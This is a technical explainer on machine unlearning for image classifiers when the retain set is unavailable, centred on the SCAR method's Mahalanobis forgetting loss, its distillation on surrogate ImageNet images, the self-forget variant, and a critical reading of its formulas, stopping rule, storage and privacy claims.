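# Machine unlearning without a retain set: preserving accuracy with teacher-student distillation and out-of-distribution images

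## What is a retain set, and why might there be none?

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training data from a trained machine-learning model. The usual motive is to comply with privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the California Consumer Privacy Act, which let people demand the deletion of their data. Deleting a photograph from a disk doesn't remove its influence on a neural network's weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts. Engineers may also want to remove the influence of images that turn out to be mislabelled, under copyright or planted by an attacker. Much of the research deals with image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes.

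*Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of eighteen methods, gives the standard definitions. The original model is trained on the whole training set. The forget set is the part of that data, normally a small part, whose influence must be removed, and the retain set is the rest. The retrained model starts from random weights and is trained only on the retain set. Because the forget set has no influence on the retrained model, an unlearning method succeeds to the degree that its result behaves like that model. Retraining after every deletion request would remove the influence completely, but it takes about as much computation as the original training, and it is impossible without a retain set.

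Most measurements in the field are accuracies, or shares of correctly labelled images. Retain accuracy is measured on the retain set, forget accuracy on the forget set, and test accuracy on images from the same source that were not used in training. When unlearning removes a whole class, researchers often measure retain accuracy on test images of the kept classes and forget accuracy on test images of the removed class instead.

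### Removing a class and removing random samples

Class removal takes out every example of one class. *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning* (Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues, 2022) gives face recognition as an application, since each person is a class. Random-sample removal takes out a random share of the images from all classes. *DUCK* (Cotogni, Bonato and colleagues, 2023) compares it to patients withdrawing their records from a hospital's prediction model, which should go on predicting the same illnesses without those patients' data.

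The right outcome for forgetting a whole class differs from the right outcome for forgetting random images. Cotogni and colleagues measured both on CIFAR-100, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in 100 classes, 50,000 of them for training. When they left out one class and retrained, the new model labelled 0% of that class's test images correctly, because it had no examples to learn the label from. When they left out a random tenth of the training images, the retrained model still labelled 76.87% of the missing images correctly, because it had learned the classes from other images. This was close to its 77.27% on test images, whereas the original model scored 99.63% on the tenth that was left out.

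In random-sample removal, a good method lowers forget accuracy from nearly 100% to about 77%. Lowering it to zero would be a mistake, because if the network did far worse on the forgotten images than on unseen ones, they would be as conspicuous as memorised images. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) likewise defines the goal as performance on the forget set close to that on a held-out test set.

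Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* that imitating the retrained model is the aim when unlearning is for privacy, but someone who wants to remove offensive or biased patterns may simply want the lowest possible performance on the forget set.

### Why forgetting does damage

Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps to lower its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. The simplest way to make the network forget is gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to raise the loss on the forget set. But the classes share weights. The weights that respond to fins and scales help the network recognize every kind of fish, so a step that spoils them for one kind spoils them for the others.

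Cheng and colleagues measured this spillover on a network that sorted CIFAR-100 images into 20 broad groups, one of them fish. They tried to make it forget one kind of fish, aquarium fish. Gradient ascent lowered accuracy on test images of aquarium fish from 90% to 56%, so the forgetting was far from complete. Yet accuracy on the four other kinds of fish also dropped, from 80% to 59%, while accuracy on the 95 unrelated classes dropped only from about 85% to 81%. An average over all 99 retained classes would hide most of the harm, because only 4 of them are fish.

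The usual remedy is to train on the retain set during forgetting or straight afterwards. Cotogni and colleagues tested how much this matters using their method, DUCK. It works on feature vectors, the lists of numbers that a network computes for an image just before its final layer, and moves those of the forget images towards the average of the nearest wrong class. A second loss term trains the network on the retain set in the ordinary way. With the forgetting term alone, accuracy on CIFAR-100 test images of the kept classes fell from 77.6% to 60.2% in class removal. In random-sample removal, test accuracy fell from 77.2% to 8.8%, because the forget images come from every class and forgetting them damages every class. With both terms, accuracy was 77.2% in class removal and 76.7% in random-sample removal.

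Those collapses somewhat overstate the need for the retain set, because the researchers kept the other settings as they had tuned them for the complete method. Plain gradient ascent with a stopping rule, which also uses only the forget set, kept 60.8% test accuracy in the random-sample case, though that is still a loss of sixteen points. Training on the retain set alone did little to make the network forget. When Cotogni and colleagues switched off the forgetting term, the network still recognised 98.9% of the random samples it was meant to lose.

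Researchers therefore normally assume access to the retain set. Cadet and colleagues give all eighteen methods in their benchmark access to it. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025), a critique of how researchers evaluate unlearning, sorts methods by whether they use the retain set and notes that those without it often lose retain accuracy.

### Why the retain set may be missing

Chundawat and colleagues doubt that the assumption holds in practice, largely for commercial reasons. Companies train on public collections, data bought from marketplaces, and data that cloud services make available for a limited time, often charging for each access. After training, companies use the finished model rather than the data. Public collections may disappear, a private copy of everything is expensive to store, and data can get lost. The researchers also give a legal reason. Regulations set deadlines for deletion,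 so the data may be gone before any unlearning method can run.

Bonato, Cotogni and Sabetta (2024), in *Is Retain Set All You Need in Machine Unlearning?*, add that privacy concerns may leave an engineer with only the forget set. They also note that in a collection like ImageNet, with more than a million photographs, a small forget set leaves an enormous retain set, and repairing the model with it can take a very long time. In that case the retain set exists but is slow to use. In their own CIFAR-100 experiments the retain set took up 145 megabytes, against 1.5 for the forget set, so its size matters only with much larger collections.

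Ownership, licences and cost are more convincing reasons than the law to expect no retain set, although Chundawat and colleagues and Bonato and colleagues both argue from plausible situations, not documented cases. A deletion request covers only the data of the person who makes it, which is the forget set, so everyone else's records can stay unless, for example, a consent form sets an expiry date for all of them. In *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) also read the GDPR as permitting temporary storage of data for unlearning. They address the opposite problem, because they want to delete the forget set at once. Their method uses the retain set and a gradient, a record of how the loss responds to each weight, that the engineers save at the end of training.

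### What a method may still hold

A retain-free method uses no examples from the retain set, but it may use other information. All of these methods have the model's weights, and many also have the forget set. Some, including SCAR, the method of Bonato and colleagues, use surrogate images from outside the training data to stand in for the retain set. SCAR also relies on class statistics, the average and spread of each class's feature vectors, which must be computed and saved while the training data is still available. In class removal, the name of the class can replace the forget set, but this does not work in random-sample removal because no name identifies the individual images.

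Among the methods that use the least data, *POUR* (2025) removes a class using only the weights and the forget set. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) study this forget-only setting theoretically in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*. They start from the observation that two different training sets can produce the same model yet require different results after the same deletion. Chundawat and colleagues use only the weights and the name of the class.

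| Retain set | Forget set | What else the method holds, besides the weights | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | validation images | the benchmark of Cadet and colleagues |
| yes | no | a saved gradient | Newatia and colleagues |
| no | yes | surrogate images, class statistics | SCAR, by Bonato and colleagues |
| no | yes | nothing | *POUR* |
| no | no | class name, surrogate images, class statistics | the "self-forget" variant of SCAR |
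| no | no | class name | Chundawat and colleagues |

Papers name these settings inconsistently. Chundawat and colleagues use "zero-shot" to mean that the method sees no training samples. *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning with Proxy Adversarial Data Generation* (2025) uses it for a setting where only the remaining data is unavailable. In *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning*, Ahmed, Basaran and colleagues (2025) call the same method both "source-free" and "zero-shot".

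### Distillation: the original model as teacher

A method that cannot train on the retain set needs another record of how the network should behave, and the original model can serve as one. Distillation uses this record by training one network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher, whose weights stay fixed. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* and used it to compress large models into small ones. In unlearning, the two networks are normally the same size. The teacher is the original model, and the student is either a copy of it that is trained to forget or, in the work of Chundawat and colleagues, an untrained network of the same design.

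The probabilities come from a function called the softmax. A classifier's final layer computes a raw score z for each class, and the softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it makes the probabilities more even. Scores of 5, 2 and 0 become about 94.6%, 4.7% and 0.6% at T = 1, but 52%, 29% and 19% at T = 5. The small probabilities matter because they carry information that the top answer lacks. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot.

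To train the student one needs a measure of how far its probabilities q lie from the teacher's probabilities p. The common choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The KL divergence is zero when the teacher and student agree exactly and positive otherwise. Suppose the teacher gives three classes probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the student gives them 90%, 1% and 9%. Both choose the same class, so their accuracy is the same, but the KL divergence is about 0.18 (with natural logarithms). Training the student to reduce this divergence brings its full set of probabilities closer to the teacher's.

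Distillation requires no labels, and the images need not be the ones the teacher learned from. Hinton and colleagues trained a student on handwritten digits with every 3 left out. It still recognised 87% of the 3s in the test set, and 98.6% after they raised its built-in score for that class by an amount they chose using the test set. This is encouraging for retain-free unlearning because it shows that a student can learn a class from pictures of other things, but the student might also learn the class it is supposed to lose.

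### A single score for keeping and forgetting

Unlearning has two aims that pull against each other, and Cotogni and colleagues devised the Adaptive Unlearning Score (AUS) to rank methods on both at once:

AUS = (1 − (A₀ − A)) / (1 + Δ)

A₀ is the original model's test accuracy and A is the unlearned model's, both expressed as fractions. In class removal, they cover only the kept classes. Δ is the distance from the forgetting target. In class removal, Δ is the forget accuracy on test images, because the target is zero. In random-sample removal, Δ is the gap between test accuracy and accuracy on the forget set.

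In class removal, an untouched CIFAR-100 model has lost no accuracy, so the numerator is 1. It still labels 77.5% of the unwanted class correctly, so its score is 1/(1 + 0.775) = 0.563. In random-sample removal, the same model has a gap of only 0.996 − 0.772 = 0.224, so it scores about 0.82. Scores from the two settings are therefore not comparable. Cotogni and colleagues read a score below 0.5 as a sign that unlearning has harmed the model. They attribute a score above 1 to chance or to an original model that had not finished learning. Because the score uses only accuracies, a high one does not rule out that a membership inference attack could still pick out the forget set. Such an attack tries to tell from a model's outputs whether given data was in its training set.

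The formula is also biased toward models whose test accuracy is close to the original model's, although the standard for unlearning is the retrained model. On CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100, the retrained model in random-sample removal reached 84.1% test accuracy against the original's 88.5%, and so scored only 0.950. DUCK scored higher, at 0.986, even though it is meant to imitate the retrained model. Part of the accuracy gap between the original and retrained models may come from shorter training, since Bonato and colleagues list 300 passes through the data for the original and 200 for the retrained one.

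## How does one method, SCAR, use unrelated images to forget without a retain set?

Bonato and colleagues presented SCAR (Selective-distillation for Class and Architecture-agnostic unleaRning) at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2024. SCAR's student starts as a copy of the teacher and trains on forget-set images and surrogate images at the same time. On the forget-set images, training moves the student's feature vectors towards those of other classes, much as in DUCK, an earlier method from the same group. The surrogate images, normally 10,000 photographs picked at random from ImageNet, replace the retain set that DUCK trains on. On these, training keeps the student's probabilities close to the teacher's.

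### What engineers must save while they have the data

SCAR works on feature vectors, which are the outputs of the network's backbone (every layer before the final one). In ResNet-18, the 18-layer network used in most of the experiments, a feature vector has 512 numbers. While the training data is still available, the engineers run each class's images through the backbone and save the mean vector μ and covariance matrix S of that class's feature vectors. The diagonal of this 512-by-512 matrix holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries record how each pair of features varies together.

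With these statistics it is possible to compute the Mahalanobis distance from a feature vector x to a class Q:

d(x, Q) = √((x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ))

If S is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary Euclidean distance. Otherwise, S⁻¹ gives less weight to displacements in directions where the class varies more.

A small example with two features shows the effect. A forget image has the feature vector (0, 0). Class A has its centre at (2.5, 0), and its two features vary independently, each with variance 1. Class B has its centre at (2, 2), also with variances of 1, but its features have a correlation of 0.9, so its cloud is a narrow ellipse stretched along the diagonal. By straight-line distance A is nearer, at 2.5 against 2.83. The Mahalanobis distance to A is still 2.5. For B the calculation is

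d² = (2² + 2² − 2 × 0.9 × 2 × 2) / (1 − 0.9²) = 0.8 / 0.19 ≈ 4.21

so d is about 2.05, and B is nearer. The image lies along B's long axis, where B's own members often stray far from the centre. If B had its centre at (2, −2) instead, the straight-line distance would again be 2.83, but the Mahalanobis distance would be 8.94.

### Three corrections to the covariance

Covariance matrices computed directly from the data work badly, so SCAR applies three corrections to them. *FeCAM* (Goswami, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had used the same corrections for continual learning, in which a network learns new classes without keeping images of the old ones.

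Tukey's transform raises every feature to a power δ. Many features have long upper tails, but a mean and covariance describe features well only if their distribution is roughly bell-shaped. In class removal, Bonato and colleagues set δ to 0.5, which shortens the tail by taking square roots. Values of 0.04, 1 and 9 become 0.2, 1 and 3. In random-sample removal, they set δ to 1, which leaves the features unchanged. Goswami and colleagues compute the covariance from the transformed features. If SCAR does the same, engineers preparing for both kinds of request need two sets of statistics, because they can't derive the covariance of the square roots from the covariance of the raw values.

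The next correction, shrinkage, deals with a shortage of images. A CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images, fewer than the 512 features. The feature vectors of 500 images can spread out in at most 499 independent directions, so in at least 13 directions the estimated variance is zero, and the matrix has no inverse. Shrinkage adds average values to the matrix:

S′ = S + γ₀V₀I + γ₁V₁(1 − I)

V₀ is the average variance, V₁ is the average covariance between different features, I is the identity matrix, and the 1 in the brackets is a matrix of ones. The weights γ₀ and γ₁ set how much to add.

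Normalisation then divides each covariance by the standard deviations of its two features, which turns the matrix into a correlation matrix with ones on its diagonal. Without this step, a widely scattered class would seem close even to distant points. For example, suppose there is a single feature, and one class has a standard deviation of 3 and a centre 6 away, while another has a standard deviation of 1 and a centre 2.5 away. Their Mahalanobis distances are 2 and 2.5, so the first class would count as closer even though its centre is much farther away. After normalisation, the correlations between features still affect the distance, but their variances no longer do.

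The corrections greatly improve accuracy, at least in continual learning. Goswami and colleagues taught a network the CIFAR-100 classes in stages, then classified images by their nearest class centre. After the last stage, accuracy was 51.6% with straight-line distance and 14.6% with the uncorrected Mahalanobis distance. Shrinkage raised the Mahalanobis result to 44.6%, shrinkage and Tukey's transform together raised it to 52.1%, and all three corrections raised it to 62.1%.

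SCAR applies stronger shrinkage than they did, though. They used weights of 1 in that experiment, while Bonato and colleagues used 3 in almost every setting and 6 for random-sample removal on TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes. Suppose the example's two features are among 512 whose variances are all 1 and whose covariances average about zero. With weights of 3, each variance grows from 1 to 4 while the covariance stays at 0.9, so the correlation drops from 0.9 to about 0.23. The distance to B then rises from 2.05 to 2.56, which makes A the nearest class again. At these settings, the Mahalanobis distance may differ much less from the straight-line distance.

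### The forgetting loss

For each forget image, SCAR computes the distance from the student's current feature vector to every class except the image's own, and picks the nearest. The forgetting loss is the average of these smallest distances over a batch of forget images:

L_M = (1/N) Σⱼ d(xⱼ, Q*ⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the feature vector of the j-th image, Q*ⱼ is its nearest wrong class and N is the number of forget images in the batch. Each training step adjusts the backbone to reduce the loss, which moves the forget images' feature vectors towards their nearest wrong classes. A vector's nearest wrong class can change as the vector moves, but the class statistics stay fixed because they describe the original model.

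For class removal, it makes sense to aim at the nearest wrong class rather than a random one. In *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025) found that a CIFAR-10 network retrained without automobiles labelled most of them as trucks. SCAR therefore pushes a model in roughly the right direction, but doesn't fully match retraining. They trained a simple classifier to recognise trucks from a network's truck score alone, then gave it the scores for automobile test images. It classified 90% of them as trucks when the scores came from retrained models, and 56% when they came from a model after SCAR.

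SCAR's aim is harder to justify when the images to forget are a random sample. A model retrained without those images would still label most of them correctly, but SCAR's forgetting loss moves every one towards a wrong class, including the easy ones. Only the decision of when to stop keeps SCAR from misclassifying too many of them.

### The distillation loss

The second loss compares the student with the teacher on surrogate images. With p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, the formula in the paper is

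L_TD = ½ KL(q‖p) + ½ KL(p‖q)

averaged over a batch of surrogate images. Bonato and colleagues call this the Jensen-Shannon divergence, but it is a different quantity. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each set of probabilities with the mixture of the two, m = (p + q)/2:

JS = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

Suppose the teacher's probabilities p for three classes are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student's probabilities q are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. KL(p‖q) is about 0.085 and KL(q‖p) is about 0.092, so the printed formula gives 0.089. The true Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with their mixture (0.6, 0.25 and 0.15), is 0.022.

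For similar outputs like these, the gap is close to a constant factor of four, which a different weight on the loss would cancel out, but this would not work for very different outputs. If the teacher gives two classes 99.9% and 0.1% and the student reverses them, the printed formula gives 6.89 and the Jensen-Shannon divergence gives 0.69. The Jensen-Shannon divergence can never exceed ln 2, about 0.693, whereas the printed formula has no upper limit and so penalizes confident disagreement far more. Anyone who rebuilds SCAR from the paper has to choose between the two, and the published weights suit only one.

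SCAR also applies the temperature T unusually, dividing only the teacher's scores by it, whereas Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature of teacher and student together. This makes no difference in class removal, where Bonato and colleagues set T to 1. In random-sample removal they set it to 5 for CIFAR-10, 2.5 for CIFAR-100 and 1.8 for TinyImageNet. At those settings even a perfect copy of the teacher has a loss above zero, and training makes the student less confident than the teacher. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so accuracy need not suffer. But membership inference attacks use unusual confidence as one sign that an image was in the training set, so some of SCAR's success against them may come from the temperature rather than from forgetting.

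Nothing in the formula refers to the retained classes, so the formula alone doesn't explain why this loss preserves accuracy on images that the student never sees during unlearning.

### Adding the losses and knowing when to stop

The student trains on a weighted sum of the two losses:

L = λ₁L_M + λ₂L_TD

Bonato and colleagues keep the forgetting weight λ₁ at 1 and set the distillation weight λ₂ to 5 in class removal and to between 5 and 8 in random-sample removal. The forgetting loss can still contribute more to the total, because the two losses have different scales. For one forget image at a distance of 2.05 and one surrogate image with a divergence of 0.089, the sum is 2.05 + 5 × 0.089, or about 2.5, most of it from forgetting. Both losses are necessary. When the researchers removed the distillation loss in random-sample removal, accuracy collapsed.

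The weights, temperatures, learning rate and δ differ between datasets or between the two kinds of removal. This is awkward for a retain-free method, because an engineer can't choose these values well without measuring how they affect retain accuracy, which requires labelled images of the retained classes.

SCAR checks forget accuracy after each epoch (one pass through the data) and stops when it has fallen to a threshold ε or after 30 epochs, whichever comes first. (The paper states this rule with the symbol for retain accuracy, but it must mean forget accuracy.) The threshold ε is zero for class removal and the original model's test accuracy for random-sample removal.

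The rule for random-sample removal is flawed because its threshold stays fixed while test accuracy falls during unlearning. On CIFAR-100, the original model's test accuracy was 77.2%. SCAR finished with 75.6% on the forget images, just under the threshold, but by then test accuracy had dropped to 73.2%. On TinyImageNet, Bonato and colleagues report final accuracies of 66.5% on forget images and 61.4% on test images, compared with 63.2% and 63.5% for the retrained model. SCAR thus tends to stop while the network still does somewhat better on the forgotten images than on new ones. A threshold that followed the student's test accuracy would avoid this, but it would require labelled test images during unlearning, whereas the published rule requires only one saved number.

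### Forgetting a class from its name alone

In the variant that Bonato and colleagues call self-forget, the engineer has neither the retain set nor the forget set, only the name of the class to remove. The original model first classifies all the surrogate images. Because a classifier must give every image a label, a few will receive the label of the unwanted class, even if none of the images show anything from the training classes. These few replace the forget set, and SCAR moves their feature vectors towards the nearest wrong class. It uses the other images for the distillation loss. Standard SCAR uses every surrogate image for distillation, including those that the teacher assigns to the class to be removed.

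The substitute works nearly as well as the real images:

| Dataset | Version | Retain accuracy (test images) | Forget accuracy (test images) | AUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | standard | 87.7% | 1.0% | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-10 | self-forget | 87.2% | 1.2% | 0.974 |
| CIFAR-100 | standard | 72.9% | 2.0% | 0.935 |
| CIFAR-100 | self-forget | 71.1% | 0.7% | 0.929 |
| TinyImageNet | standard | 63.0% | 0.6% | 0.940 |
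| TinyImageNet | self-forget | 60.8% | 0.8% | 0.917 |

Retain accuracy is about two points lower on the two harder datasets and half a point lower on CIFAR-10. All of these differences are within the variation between runs, or close to it.

Self-forget needs more surrogate images than standard SCAR. When Bonato and colleagues varied the number, standard SCAR's score hardly changed, while self-forget's rose up to about 6,000 images and then levelled off. This is probably because only a small share of the surrogate images can replace the forget set. With 100 classes, 6,000 surrogate images supply an average of 60 per class, compared with the 500 real images in a CIFAR-100 forget set. With 1,000 images, the average would be ten, and a class that few surrogate images resemble might get none.

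No number of surrogate images would make self-forget work for random-sample removal, where a class name cannot identify the individual photographs.

Self-forget still depends on the saved means and covariances because it uses the same forgetting loss as standard SCAR. Bonato and colleagues nevertheless describe it as the first attempt at class removal that needs no training data, no forget data and no specific information retained from training, such as gradient updates. Chundawat and colleagues had already removed classes two years earlier using only the weights and the class name.

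### How much the choice of distance matters

To test whether the Mahalanobis distance is worth the added complexity, Bonato and colleagues ran SCAR with two simpler measures in the forgetting loss. One was the straight-line distance to the class centre, and the other was cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. Neither uses the covariance matrix. The table gives the AUS, with the standard deviation over ten runs.

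| Dataset and setting | Cosine similarity | Straight-line distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, class removal | 0.933 ± 0.031 | 0.924 ± 0.032 | 0.935 ± 0.025 |
| CIFAR-100, random-sample removal | 0.934 ± 0.008 | 0.857 ± 0.011 | 0.934 ± 0.011 |
| TinyImageNet, class removal | 0.912 ± 0.021 | 0.881 ± 0.023 | 0.940 ± 0.019 |
| TinyImageNet, random-sample removal | 0.883 ± 0.012 | 0.806 ± 0.018 | 0.886 ± 0.011 |

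Straight-line distance is clearly worse than the Mahalanobis distance in random-sample removal. On TinyImageNet, it gave a test accuracy of 49.2%, compared with 61.4% for the Mahalanobis distance. But cosine similarity matches the Mahalanobis distance in three of the four rows and trails it by just over one standard deviation in the fourth.

In the table, cosine similarity does about as well as the Mahalanobis distance without using any information about the shape of each class. This doesn't support Bonato and colleagues' conclusion that such information is fundamental to the method. Speed is a stronger argument for the Mahalanobis distance, because SCAR took about 22% longer with cosine similarity. Straight-line distance may also have done poorly because of the loss weights, rather than because it ignores class shape. Changing the measure changes the size of the forgetting loss, and so its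 balance against distillation, unless the weights are tuned separately for each measure.

Work on continual learning also suggests that the covariances probably help little. Goswami and colleagues found that straight-line distance works very well for the classes the network's backbone was trained on, because their features form compact, nearly round clouds. The Mahalanobis distance was far better only for classes added later. In SCAR's experiments, the network is trained on all the classes from the beginning.

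### What "retain-free" still retains

If cosine similarity works nearly as well, the covariance matrices take up a lot of storage for little benefit. Goswami and colleagues needed 106 megabytes for the statistics of 100 classes with 512 features each, the same numbers as for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The means alone would take up about 0.2 megabytes. Bonato and colleagues report that SCAR needs 31 megabytes on CIFAR-100, against 146 for methods that hold the retain set, but their figure for SCAR counts only the surrogate images and the forget set. Adding the class statistics brings it to roughly 137 megabytes, which removes most of the saving. The matrices are symmetric, so engineers could halve their size by storing only one side of the diagonal. The saving also grows with larger images, because the size of the statistics depends only on the number of classes and features.

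Privacy is a more serious problem than storage. The means and covariances come from the training data, including the images that somebody later asks to have deleted. Bonato and colleagues write that they store the statistics in a way that prevents "any data leakage", but they offer no argument for this. Averaging over 500 images hides each one fairly well, but anyone who has the mean and the other 499 feature vectors can calculate the missing vector exactly.

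When SCAR removes a whole class, engineers can simply delete that class's statistics before they start, because the method never uses them. When it removes random samples, the forget images come from every class and have contributed to every mean and covariance that SCAR uses, so they influence the targets used to forget them. Engineers could subtract this contribution from the statistics if they had the forget set and a record of how many images each class had, but the published procedure does not include this step.

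SCAR's dependence on saved statistics also limits where it can be used. A company that kept only a classifier's weights and lost the training data cannot run SCAR, because it can no longer compute the class means and covariances. *DISCERN* (2026), a retain-free method for removing classes one after another, also assumes access to statistics from the original training data. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) avoids this requirement by using only the model and a surrogate dataset. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* groups SCAR with the methods that train or distil on the retain set.

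## Why do unrelated images preserve accuracy, and which ones work?

SCAR's student keeps most of its accuracy on CIFAR-100, although the only CIFAR-100 images it receives during unlearning are the ones it has to forget. The rest are ImageNet photographs, many of them of things that no CIFAR-100 class covers, such as violins. These photographs are useful because a classifier assigns class probabilities to any image. A CIFAR-100 network spreads its probability for a violin over its hundred classes, based on the edges, curves and textures that its filters detect. It relies on the same filters to recognise bicycles and bears. If the forgetting loss damages those filters, the student's probabilities for the violin move away from the teacher's. The distillation loss then rises, and the next training steps undo some of the damage.

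A toy network shows when this works. Suppose it scores an image with a weighted sum of two features, and the teacher's weights are 2 and 1. The teacher gives surrogate images with features (1, 1) and (1, −1) scores of 3 and 1. Only the weights 2 and 1 produce both scores, so a student that matches the teacher on these two images will match it on every image, including a new one with features (3, 2), which scores 8. But if the second surrogate image had features (2, 2), any two weights that add up to 3 would fit. A student with weights 0 and 3 would match the teacher on both surrogate images but give the new image 6 instead of 8.

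Real networks are not linear, so agreement on surrogate images does not guarantee agreement elsewhere. Still, the example suggests that surrogate images need to produce varied features. Images very unlike the training data may not do this. According to *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), a network's outputs often approach a constant as its inputs move further from the training data. If the teacher gives the same answer for every surrogate image, those images constrain the student very little.

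Bonato and colleagues support their choice of surrogates with a plot of feature vectors, reduced to two dimensions by t-SNE. ImageNet photographs formed clusters in the same places as the CIFAR-100 classes. This kind of overlap may help, but it isn't necessary. Asano and Saeed (2021), in *The Augmented Image Prior*, trained a student only on crops of a single photograph. In their t-SNE plot, the crops were bunched in the middle and the CIFAR-10 test images lay around the outside, yet students trained this way labelled up to 94% of those test images correctly.

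### Earlier work on training new students

Researchers used unrelated images for distillation before applying them to unlearning. Kulkarni, Patil and Karande (2017), in *Knowledge distillation using unlabeled mismatched images*, used CIFAR-10 photographs to teach a new student to read handwritten digits. The student reached 98.1% accuracy, compared with 99.1% for its teacher and 84.5% for a student trained on random noise. The researchers reasoned that a network's first filters respond to edges and blobs, which are common in photographs and rare in noise. In fully connected networks, which lack such filters, noise worked almost as well as photographs. Fang, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *Mosaicking to Distill*, which Bonato and colleagues cite, make a similar argument about larger patterns. Many animal species have fur, for example, so a picture of one carries information about others.

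Distillation can work even when the training images are unrelated to the task. In *Knowledge distillation*, Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021) taught a student to distinguish pet breeds using only photographs of food. It reached roughly 30% accuracy, far above chance but far below what pet photographs achieve. They describe distillation as "function matching", in which the student copies the teacher's whole mapping from images to outputs, and any image gives some information about that mapping.

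In *What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?*, Frank and Davis (2024) give the most useful comparison of surrogate sets. They used up to 50,000 images from each source to train new students from a CIFAR-100 teacher that scored 77.5%.

| Images for distillation | Student's accuracy on CIFAR-100 test images |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 itself | 78.4% |
| ImageNet, without the classes it shares with CIFAR-100 | 76.7% |
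| Abstract computer graphics | 73.3% |
| Food | 71.5% |
| Randomly arranged coloured shapes | 66.0% |
| Satellite images | 61.6% |
| Pets | 49.1% |
| Aircraft | 23.0% |
| Random noise | 22.1% |

Abstract graphics preserve accuracy better than photographs of pets and aircraft, so realism matters less than variety, although the pet and aircraft collections are also small. Frank and Davis found that with good surrogate sets, the teacher predicts each of its classes about equally often. If the teacher labels nearly every surrogate image as one of a few classes, the student learns little about the boundaries between the others.

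In *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, Nayak, Mopuri and Chakraborty (2020) kept a surrogate set at about 10,000 images and varied how many of the ten CIFAR-10 classes the teacher assigned them to. The student reached 23.4% accuracy with two classes and 44.4% with all ten.

Fang and colleagues got much worse results than Frank and Davis. Their new CIFAR-100 student scored 77.9% when it learned from the original images, 50.9% from ImageNet photographs and 31.6% from pictures of house numbers. Balancing the classes lowered the ImageNet result to 41.7%. The choice of images probably explains most of the difference between the two studies. To exclude anything resembling CIFAR-100, Fang and colleagues selected ImageNet photographs that the teacher classified with low confidence, and a student may learn little from such photographs about what separates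 the classes. They balanced the set by resampling the rare classes, which they suspect made the student overfit to unusual, misclassified images. Nayak and colleagues instead added new images to the rare classes.

All these students started from random weights, whereas SCAR's student starts as a copy of its teacher and only has to keep its existing accuracy. This probably explains why standard SCAR's score hardly changes with the number of surrogate images. By contrast, when Kulkarni and colleagues trained a small CIFAR-10 student from scratch, it scored 42.9% with 5,000 surrogate images and 71.4% with 120,000.

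### What each loss contributes

Bonato and colleagues removed each loss in turn to see what distillation adds to SCAR. In the table's class-removal results, "kept" means test accuracy on the kept classes, and "forget" means accuracy on test images of the removed class. In the random-sample results, "kept" means accuracy on the full test set, and "forget" means accuracy on the forget set itself.

| Setting | Losses | CIFAR-100: kept | CIFAR-100: forget | TinyImageNet: kept | TinyImageNet: forget |
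|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class removal | neither (original model) | 77.6% | 77.5% | 68.3% | 64.6% |
| | distillation only | 72.1% | 40.0% | 63.1% | 29.8% |
| | forgetting only | 66.9% | 2.6% | 49.7% | 0.8% |
| | both | 72.9% | 2.0% | 63.0% | 0.6% |
| Random-sample removal | neither (original model) | 77.4% | 99.6% | 68.1% | 84.8% |
| | distillation only | 76.5% | 99.2% | 64.8% | 80.5% |
| | forgetting only | 18.8% | 19.7% | 5.9% | 5.5% |
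| | both | 73.2% | 75.6% | 61.4% | 66.5% |

Distillation matters most in random-sample removal, where it raises test accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 18.8% to 73.2%. The 18.8% overstates the damage from omitting distillation, because SCAR checks its stopping rule only once per epoch. Forget accuracy ended at 19.7% without distillation, so a single epoch must have taken it from above the 77.2% threshold to far below it. Smaller steps or more frequent checks would probably have preserved much of the test accuracy, since plain gradient ascent with a stopping rule did far less damage.

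In class removal, distillation raises retain accuracy by six points on CIFAR-100 and thirteen on TinyImageNet. However, a student with no surrogate images still gets two thirds of its CIFAR-100 answers right.

Distillation alone gives odd results in class removal. Retain accuracy on CIFAR-100 drops by more than five points, slightly more than with the complete method, so the forgetting loss can't be the only cause of SCAR's drop in accuracy. Accuracy on the class to be removed drops much further, from 77.5% to 40.0%, although nothing in the published distillation loss refers to that class. In random-sample removal, distillation alone lowers the same network's test accuracy by less than one point, and the published settings for the distillation loss differ between the two tasks only in temperature and weight.

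Bonato and colleagues note that forget accuracy stays high without the forgetting loss, but they don't explain why it still falls by half. Perhaps their code treats the removed class differently, for instance by leaving its output out of the comparison with the teacher. If so, the distillation loss causes part of the forgetting in class removal, and the table doesn't cleanly separate the effects of the two losses.

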